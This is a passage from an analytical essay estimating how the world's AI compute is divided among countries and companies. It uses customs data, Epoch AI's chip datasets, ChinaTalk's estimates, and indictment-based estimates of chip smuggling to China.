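Epoch AI's summary gives the American share as 72 percent and the Chinese share as 10 percent, without ranges. If a tenth of the compute credited to countries other than these two were really in China, China's share would rise from 10 to almost 12 percent. The same amount of compute would raise the American share from 72 to 74 percent at most. The American figure is therefore fairly secure against such mistakes, which would change the Chinese figure by a much larger proportion.

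Two other figures come from the news report by 何, which wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington and so deserves some caution. The American share of newly acquired compute reportedly rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. At recent growth rates, that half-year accounts for about two fifths of everything acquired since 2022, which would put the American share of the earlier compute at about 68 percent. 何 also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. (That this equals the share of compute held by all other countries is a coincidence.)

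### 18 percent of the chips, 10 percent of the compute

If both Chinese figures cover the same period, the average chip in China is much weaker than the average chip elsewhere. China has 10 units of compute for every 18 chips, and the rest of the world has 90 units for every 82. The ratio is

$$\frac{10/18}{90/82} \approx 0.51$$

so a chip in China has on average about half the computing power of one outside it. Rounding in the two shares could move this to anywhere between 46 and 55 percent.

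何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on lower-performing models and to the export controls. The H20 is the extreme case, with about a seventh of the performance of an H100. If chips outside China averaged one H100 each, and China had only H20s and chips as fast as the H100, nearly 60 percent of its chips would have to be H20s to bring its average down to half an H100. But many of its chips, including most of Huawei's, fall between the two.

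The gap also grows when other countries' chips improve. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates their total computing power at 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e each. Each TPU therefore has about as much computing power as 17 H20s. Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65 percent in a single quarter, but their computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. A country that can't buy the newest models could increase its chip count as quickly as everyone else and still lose share in compute.

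The 10 percent figure is better for most purposes because chips differ in computing power. The 18 percent figure mainly shows how counts of "GPUs" or "AI chips" can mislead when a source doesn't name the model. Neither figure accounts for memory bandwidth, so China's share of inference capacity may be above 10 percent.

### The Malaysian mismatch

Every international shipment should be recorded twice, as an export by one country and as an import by another. Juniewicz compared these records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

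Two countries' records of the same trade normally differ by a few percent, because import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and because goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These effects are too small to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion, but smuggling could explain it. Someone who sends restricted Nvidia servers from Malaysia to China has good reason to hide them from Malaysian officials, who may pass the information to Washington. The buyer has less to fear from Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce American export controls, and may declare the goods correctly.

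At least part of the gap may also come from differences in how countries record trade. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination that the exporter declares. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Nobody has lied to Malaysian customs, although the sale to China may still have broken US law. Some of the servers may also not have contained AI chips. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and the two totals can't support a much stronger conclusion.

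An estimate of national shares based on Malaysia's export records counts the $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia, while one based on China's import records counts them in China. At an assumed $40,000 per H100e, including a share of the server's cost, the servers would amount to 80,000 H100e. That is about 4 percent of China's compute and less than 0.5 percent of the world total.

Smuggling by all routes is larger, with Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total. If the customs figures had missed all of those chips and credited them to other countries, China's actual share would be about 15 percent instead of 10. The explorer probably misses fewer, since some could appear in Chinese import records, but it would miss any chips declared falsely at both ends.

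Malaysia's imports illustrate how a suspicious route can also carry plenty of ordinary trade. Notebookcheck reports that the country imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from January to April 2025, 32 percent more than in all of 2024. Imports over those 16 months totaled about $11.3 billion, so the $3.2 billion gap equals at most 28 percent of Malaysia's GPU imports for 2024 and 2025. Malaysia is also building many data centers, but observers could not tell at the time whether the chips were for those, for stockpiles or for customers in other countries. One analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware thought the surge might be a rush to import chips before an American rule due to take effect in May 2025, or that the goods might be processed in Malaysia before going elsewhere.

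Nvidia reports its revenue by the customer's billing location, as Notebookcheck points out, so its accounts don't show where the chips end up. A sale billed to Singapore, for example, may involve chips that never go there.

### Transshipment and warehouses

Other evidence suggests that the Malaysian route is one of several. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify chips moving to China through Southeast Asia. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low, because they cover only six months of government records and only chips that the documents mention explicitly. It also describes Megaspeed, reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of this hardware from 2022 to 2025 and may have owners with ties to China.

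If Megaspeed's chips are still running in Southeast Asian data centers, the customs records place them correctly, even if Chinese companies own or rent them. The records are wrong only about chips that left the region without a matching declaration. The 10 percent can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent for Chinese owners, partly because customs records count chips by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips.

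Even a correct record shows only that a chip has arrived in a country, where it may be sitting in a warehouse. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were being stored in Hong Kong in late 2026. Beijing had let some H200s into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e. That is nearly as much as the median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

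Hong Kong has its own customs authority and publishes separate trade statistics. An estimator who counts Hong Kong as part of China would add the whole stockpile to China's share before any of the chips were in use. Counting only chips with a mainland import record would leave the stockpile out, then add it all at once if Beijing gave its approval. American companies also have chips in storage, when deliveries arrive before a building or its power supply is ready. Import records don't show which chips are in use, so the 72 percent is a share of the compute delivered, and the share in operation could be somewhat different.

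## Assigning chips to the companies that own or use them

Customs records show which country a chip went to, but not who bought it or whose models run on it. Epoch AI has three linked datasets for those questions. Chip Sales estimates how much AI compute exists, and Chip Owners divides that total among the buyers. Chip Users, added in September 2026, estimates how much of it the leading AI developers use, whoever owns the chips.

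### The world total

You et al. start from what each chip designer discloses. For AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, that is revenue. AMD said its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and the main model reportedly cost $10,000 to $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from that model, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 chips, a 1.5-fold range due to the uncertain price alone.

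Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's managers have said that custom chips make up 65 to 70 percent of this revenue and networking the rest, which puts custom chip revenue at $8 to 8.5 billion. You et al. estimate Google's share of that amount and divide it by a price per TPU to get the number of TPUs. They build up the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, they start from the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic, and judge that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates.

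Most of these inputs are ranges, so a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the result (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results is the error range. Epoch AI says that the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom, and that it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. TPUs account for nearly 4 million of that total, and subtracting the other designers' chips as well leaves roughly 12 to 13 million for Nvidia. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six months.

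Epoch AI's total also leaves out Nvidia chips from before 2022, Google chips from before 2023 and other designers' chips from before 2024, though the missing years matter little. It excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which would add to the American total, and those of every Chinese designer except Huawei, which would add to the Chinese total. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips.

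### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Most custom chips are easy to assign. Epoch AI credits all TPUs through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because the company has many customers and doesn't disclose each customer's share.

Nvidia reports roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, usually about 50 percent. The group it reports on varies by quarter. Sometimes it is "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and sometimes it is "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta. Financial analysts have estimated the shares of individual companies in the group, putting Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centers brought in 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data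 center revenue was about 21 percent.

Epoch AI had few new analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the old ones to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 percent, because a constant 11 percent would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. These adjustments are reasonable, but they involve a good deal of judgment.

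A share of revenue also has to become a share of chips. Hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10 percent less than other customers, so they get more chips for the same money. If $h$ is their share of the market and $d$ their discount, the correction is

$$\text{factor} = \frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at one half, this raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

### One company from megawatts to H100e

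CoreWeave is a more detailed example of the method. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips and do little else, and it has published more about its equipment than the hyperscalers have.

CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts that year, which works out to 1,472 watts per GPU, including each chip's share of the server and other equipment. Nearly all of the added GPUs were H100s or the closely related H200s, so each counts as one H100e.

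For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts. To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay for installation. By 2025 that mix was mostly Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Each Blackwell needs 2,080 to 2,258 watts and has about 2.5 times the H100's computing power.

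| | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Installed by the end of 2024 and still in use | 249,000 | 249,000 |
| Installed in 2025 | about 247,000 | about 532,000 |
| **Running at the end of 2025** | **about 497,000** | **781,000** |

The mix matters a lot here. If CoreWeave had filled its new 490 megawatts with H100s alone, it would have added only 333,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, for a total of 852,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000. (It gives the uninstalled stock as 79,000 chips, but that looks like the number needed for the whole of the next quarter. The method calls for only about 40 percent of that number, or 32,000 chips, which is also what fits the total.)

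As a check, Epoch AI estimated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The central figure is therefore probably about right. The error range looks too narrow, because the simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power needed per Blackwell, but not the assumption that CoreWeave buys the same chips as everyone else.

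Few other owners disclose this much. The 90 percent range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a gap of 1.4 million, which is larger than CoreWeave's whole fleet.

### Why 71 percent is not the American share

According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta had individually.

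The Chinese figure can be reproduced from Epoch AI's estimates. Its median estimate for the Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, and its estimates for Huawei add 710,000. The total is about 1.1 million, or 5.5 percent of 20 million. This total excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points at Epoch AI's median estimate.

The table puts the main owners together, using 20 million H100e as the total.

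| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five American hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 | about 16.5% |

The last row combines compute that Epoch AI can't assign to a specific owner with that of a few small owners, such as Tesla. It makes up about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI lists the likely owners of the unassigned compute as smaller neoclouds, companies that run their own AI, research laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for data centers that governments outside the United States promote. This row probably also includes chips smuggled into China, since Epoch AI assumes that they didn't come out of the large American companies' orders.

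CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla are also American. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Adding these three companies to the hyperscalers brings the American share by owner to about 79 percent before assigning any of the remaining compute.

The upper limit of the American share is less clear. Nvidia said that sovereign AI made up 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. If foreign companies own all of that compute, they hold around 1.3 million H100e, or 6 to 7 percent of the world total. Subtracting the smuggled chips as well and assigning everything else to American owners gives an American share of about 85 percent. The range of 79 to 85 percent is rough, but it is well above 71 percent.

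The 71 percent happens to be close to the 72 percent that the customs records give for the United States, and it would be easy to read one as confirming the other. They measure different things. The hyperscalers have data centers in many countries, and Epoch AI's ownership data don't record where a chip is. If American companies own 79 to 85 percent of the world's AI compute and 72 percent of it is on American soil, then something like 7 to 13 percent of the total is American-owned and abroad. (This ignores foreign-owned chips in the United States, and the customs figures run later, into 2026.)

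Counting only chips already in operation would raise China's share slightly. Official Nvidia sales to China had stopped by late 2025, so few of the newest chips went there. If three months of deliveries were still waiting for installation and Huawei's output was steady through the year, Chinese companies owned about 6 percent of the total in operation.

### From owners to users

Most AI chip rentals don't change national shares, because both parties are American. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, which moved about 300,000 H100e from one American company to another.

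Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Million H100e in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI bases its OpenAI figure on the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, which it converts in much the same way as CoreWeave's. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI development, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

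All five companies are American, and together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably running at the time. American companies as a whole therefore used at least that much. The five also used more than five times as much as all Chinese companies officially owned. A proper comparison would need Chinese developers' use, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far.

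### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting affects national shares when Chinese companies use chips located in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace finds that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they use remotely. They probably rent some chips in the United States too. The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other providers. But Carnegie suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries, because the US government has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders. It could restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but historically has not.

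ByteDance is the largest known case. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say its relationship with Oracle made Johor, in Malaysia, the world's second-largest AI hub. ByteDance is also working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). At 2.5 H100e each, those chips amount to 90,000 H100e, which is less than half a percent of the world total but equal to 8 percent of all the compute Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

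Outsiders often can't tell who owns or uses the chips at a given site. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100e, several times the size of the Aolani project, and lists the owner of its chips as unknown. If Chinese companies used all of that capacity, the campus would add about 50% to the 1.1 million H100e they officially owned.

Neither the American cloud providers nor anyone else has published the total compute that Chinese customers rent from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the main providers' holdings at around 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Each 1 percent of those holdings used by Chinese customers would be 160,000 H100e and would add 0.8 percentage points to China's share of world use.

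### Eight to one

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares American and Chinese AI compute by who uses it in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026). China's total therefore includes capacity that Chinese companies rent overseas, and ByteDance's rentals add the most. The paper projects that at the end of 2026 the United States will use about 8 times as much AI compute as China, and that the five largest American developers will use about 10 times as much as the five largest Chinese ones.

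The ownership figures give an idea of how strongly this affects the ratio. Suppose American companies owned 80 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies 5.5 percent, a ratio of between 14 and 15 to 1. If Chinese companies rented 4 percent of the world's compute from American owners, the American side would fall to 76 percent and the Chinese side would rise to 9.5:

$$\frac{80 - 4}{5.5 + 4} = 8$$

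So renting about 800,000 H100e, or 5 percent of what the American cloud providers hold, would lower the ratio to 8 to 1. If China's total also included the median estimate for smuggled chips, renting about 200,000 H100e would be enough. These figures use end-of-2025 quantities to illustrate the accounting, and they don't reproduce the Institute's projection. They show that estimates of a 14 to 1 American lead by ownership and an 8 to 1 lead by use can both be correct.

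A ratio between two countries doesn't fix either one's share of the world, because other countries use compute too. If their share of use is $o$, then China's share is

$$c = \frac{1 - o}{9}$$

and the American share is eight times that.

| Other countries' share of use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 18% | 73% | 9% |
| 30% | 62% | 8% |

The third row uses the 18 percent located outside the two countries, according to customs records. That is a share by location, and the share by user could be higher or lower. Across the table, China's share ranges only from 8 to 11 percent, while the American share varies by 27 points, so the ratio constrains China's share much more tightly. Reading the ratio of "about 8" as anything from 7.5 to 8.5 changes China's share in the third row by only half a point either way.

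ChinaTalk has a higher estimate, that China has access to 2.8 million H100e, including through the cloud, or about an eighth of the world total. That share is incompatible with a ratio of 8 to 1, because the United States alone would then have all the world's compute, leaving none for China. But ChinaTalk's range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the low end, about 8 percent of the world total, is consistent with the ratio. ChinaTalk's figure also isn't a projection for the end of 2026, and China's share could be lower by then.

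The gap between the two countries' top five developers is 10 to 1, wider than the national gap of 8 to 1. The American five must therefore use a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese five use of theirs, by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25. The Chip Users data suggest that the American five accounted for about half of American use at the end of 2025. If that share is the same a year later, the Chinese five use about 40 percent of China's smaller total, and China's compute is spread more thinly across companies.

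Both ratios are projections, and a decision by the Chinese government could change them. Epoch AI expected the world's compute to grow about threefold again in 2026, to around 60 million H100e. Based on the third row of the table, China would be using about 5.5 million of that. If the projection doesn't already count the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and Beijing allowed all of them to be used on the mainland, the national ratio would fall from 8:1 to about 7:1.

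## Adding up China's chip supply

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent for Chinese owners leaves out smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried to include both by estimating each route separately and adding the results.

| Route | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
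| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **about 2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Zakaria calls the total about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100e, but it is 14 percent, or about one seventh. This share counts chips by the user's country, since the last row consists of chips located in other countries. The first three rows cover chips in China and add up to 1.82 million H100e, about 9 percent of the world total.

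The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are independent, the true 90 percent range is narrower. This assumes the individual ranges are sound, which is doubtful for the remote access range.

### Legal imports

Zakaria is most confident in the figures for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia designed separate models for China. Chinese buyers could order the A100 until the export controls of October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the standard versions. When the US restricted those models a year later, Nvidia switched to the much weaker H20, which it sold until April 2025.

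The 116,000 H800s, sold over one year, make up 6 percent of the legally imported chips but 25 percent of their computing power. The 1.5 million H20s make up 76 percent of the chips and 48 percent of the computing power.

Prices suggest that the H100e undervalues the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), mainly a study of smuggling, puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, which works out to about $12,000 per chip but $80,000 per H100e. Chinese buyers could later order the H200, which counts as one H100e, for about $27,000, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Buyers paid the premium partly because they had little choice, but also for the H20's memory bandwidth, which the H100e doesn't measure.

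### Chips from Chinese designers

Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in this row. Nine smaller designers make up the rest, led by Alibaba's T-Head with about 470,000 weak chips, equal to only 70,500 H100e. Epoch AI originally left all nine out of its world total but now tracks one of them, Cambricon.

Foreign factories made important parts of the compute that ChinaTalk calls "homegrown". A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. It also stockpiled a large amount of foreign memory before controls on HBM took effect. Smuggling estimates cover finished chips and servers, so adding them to Huawei's output doesn't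 count these parts twice.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so their total computing power would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that to only 6 percent.

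Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese manufacturers can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with the memory limit because a die isn't a working AI chip until it has memory.

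The Ascends probably deliver less computing power than they are rated for. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and software determines how much of the time a chip spends calculating rather than waiting for data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also finds that Huawei's network for linking Ascends has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent, so chips working together on a training run wait longer for data from each other.

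The 910C's rating is also on the high side. The chip has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point format normally used for the H100e, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds, which makes a 910C worth about 0.77 of an H100. An H100 runs twice as fast in that 8-bit format as it does in 16-bit, and the 910C can't match the increase.

If Ascends deliver half the fraction of their rated speed that other chips do, the 710,000 H100e attributed to Huawei in Epoch AI's ownership data would shrink to 355,000, and China's share by owner would fall from 5.5 percent to just under 4 percent. For inference, though, memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The Ascends that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 equal about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output in arithmetic speed but 1.4 percent in bandwidth.

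### Remote access

The largest and least certain row in ChinaTalk's table covers overseas data centers. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, the biggest being the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, and added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and describes the lower one as more likely if press reports are accurate. Using 670,000 would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 2.5 million H100e, or 12 percent of the world's compute.

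Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs, though Zakaria doubts it because of the network delay to China. The chips in a training run mostly communicate with each other, not with users in China, and the Carnegie Endowment found signs that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asia. New US licensing requirements are a bigger obstacle. According to Crawford, the Commerce Department imposed them on November 19, 2026, on certain advanced chips and on overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

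### Does the estimate from demand confirm the total?

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how many chips China's AI work requires. He and Zakaria compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino estimates that inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keeps 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Business use is the largest part at 50,000, which he sets at 40 percent of the American level. He is least sure of the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems. He assumes that deployed inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so he estimates that China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.

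For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raises the figure by half for likely underreporting. He then scales it up to all Chinese developers, which gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so training requires 128,000 H100e. Finally, he assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are operating at a given moment:

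$$\frac{237{,}000/0.55 + 298{,}000{,}000/2{,}336}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The total depends largely on the percentage used in the final division. Using 30 percent instead of 20 gives 1.9 million, and using 10 percent gives 5.6 million. Corvino based the 20 percent figure on conversations and on ranges others have proposed.

The formula also seems to allow for idle chips twice. Dividing by 0.55 already accounts for inference chips waiting for requests, and the 2,336 hours account for training clusters sitting idle between runs. Spread over a whole year, the training work keeps about 34,000 H100e busy, so an average of 271,000 H100e are busy in China. If that is 20 percent of the fleet, the fleet is 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's figure.

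A utilization of 20 percent is especially hard to believe for rented chips, which make up more than a third of Zakaria's total. A company may leave chips it owns in boxes for months, but it has little reason to pay rent on hardware it isn't using. Corvino's projections for 2026 also show why utilization can't be treated as fixed. If Chinese inference grew fivefold, as global AI use has each year, his formula would require 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Huawei's 2026 output and a million H200s together would add less than 2 million, so growth that fast would have to come mostly from keeping existing chips busier or running models more efficiently.

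The demand estimate rules out a fleet far smaller than Corvino's minimum of 558,000 H100e, if his workload estimates are about right. But it can't distinguish a fleet of 1.4 million from one of 2.8 million. The close agreement between the two articles is probably luck. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* restates the joint result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million and warns that a single total hides differences in chip quality.

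### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Juniewicz's smuggling study for Epoch AI puts the number of H100e that had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and then reach a buyer in China (resale), so Juniewicz estimates the total separately from each step.

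The evidence on diversion comes from indictments and investigative journalism:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All others | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power, and both are uncertain. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or somewhere else. Juniewicz therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips.

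Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 191,000 H100e across all the cases. Juniewicz discounts the allegations by another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting, then assumes that the known cases are about a quarter of all diversion. A rough version of the calculation is

$$\frac{191{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000$$

which is somewhat above the full model's median of 530,000. The 25 percent detection rate is the weakest input. Juniewicz bases it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that a smuggler who gets caught once also leaves a record of earlier sales.

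Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. The rough calculation above gives about 300,000 H100e if 50 percent is hidden and 1.5 million if 90 percent is, which covers nearly all of Epoch AI's range. Feldgoise also treats the known schemes as a minimum. Juniewicz is more careful, since some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, but still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the alleged one.

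The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Juniewicz assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, with 204 to 12,000 chips each. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Some companies import chips themselves, so Juniewicz assumes that sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to 144,000.

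For the months in 2025 when the US restricted the H20, the model allows for much larger sellers. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold about $400 million of chips in that period. The resale estimate for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Juniewicz averages the two results, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. Adding the results would give 1.2 million H100e and count every chip twice. Averaging also avoids double-counting cases that appear in both sets of evidence. For example, some of the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may be the same ones that the Supermicro employees allegedly diverted.

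Averaging random draws from the two estimates pushes the median up because both have a long upper tail. This is why the combined median is closer to the resale figure, despite the extra weight on diversion. Averaging also narrows the range, because it assumes that errors in one estimate partly cancel errors in the other. That assumption may be too optimistic, since both estimates rely heavily on the same kind of press reporting.

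### How the smuggling estimates compare

Other researchers' median estimates are smaller, but the ranges overlap almost entirely. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered only 2024. ChinaTalk used their figure and added a simulation for 2025.

| | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 |

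ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is higher than CNAS's because Zakaria read the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips were A100s, which are much weaker than H100s.

For the two years together, Epoch AI estimates about 23 percent more chips than CNAS and ChinaTalk combined, and 47 percent more computing power than ChinaTalk. The gap in computing power is larger because Juniewicz thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the much faster Blackwells. Her assumption looks like the better one, because the *Financial Times* described Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell, as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also describes diverted B200s.

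These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk and the resale half of Epoch AI's model both build on CNAS. All of them are also sensitive to new cases. Zakaria found that the Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Direct records of smuggled chips are scarce. C4ADS found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in university purchases over six months and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. At $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips, a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate.

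### China's share with smuggled chips

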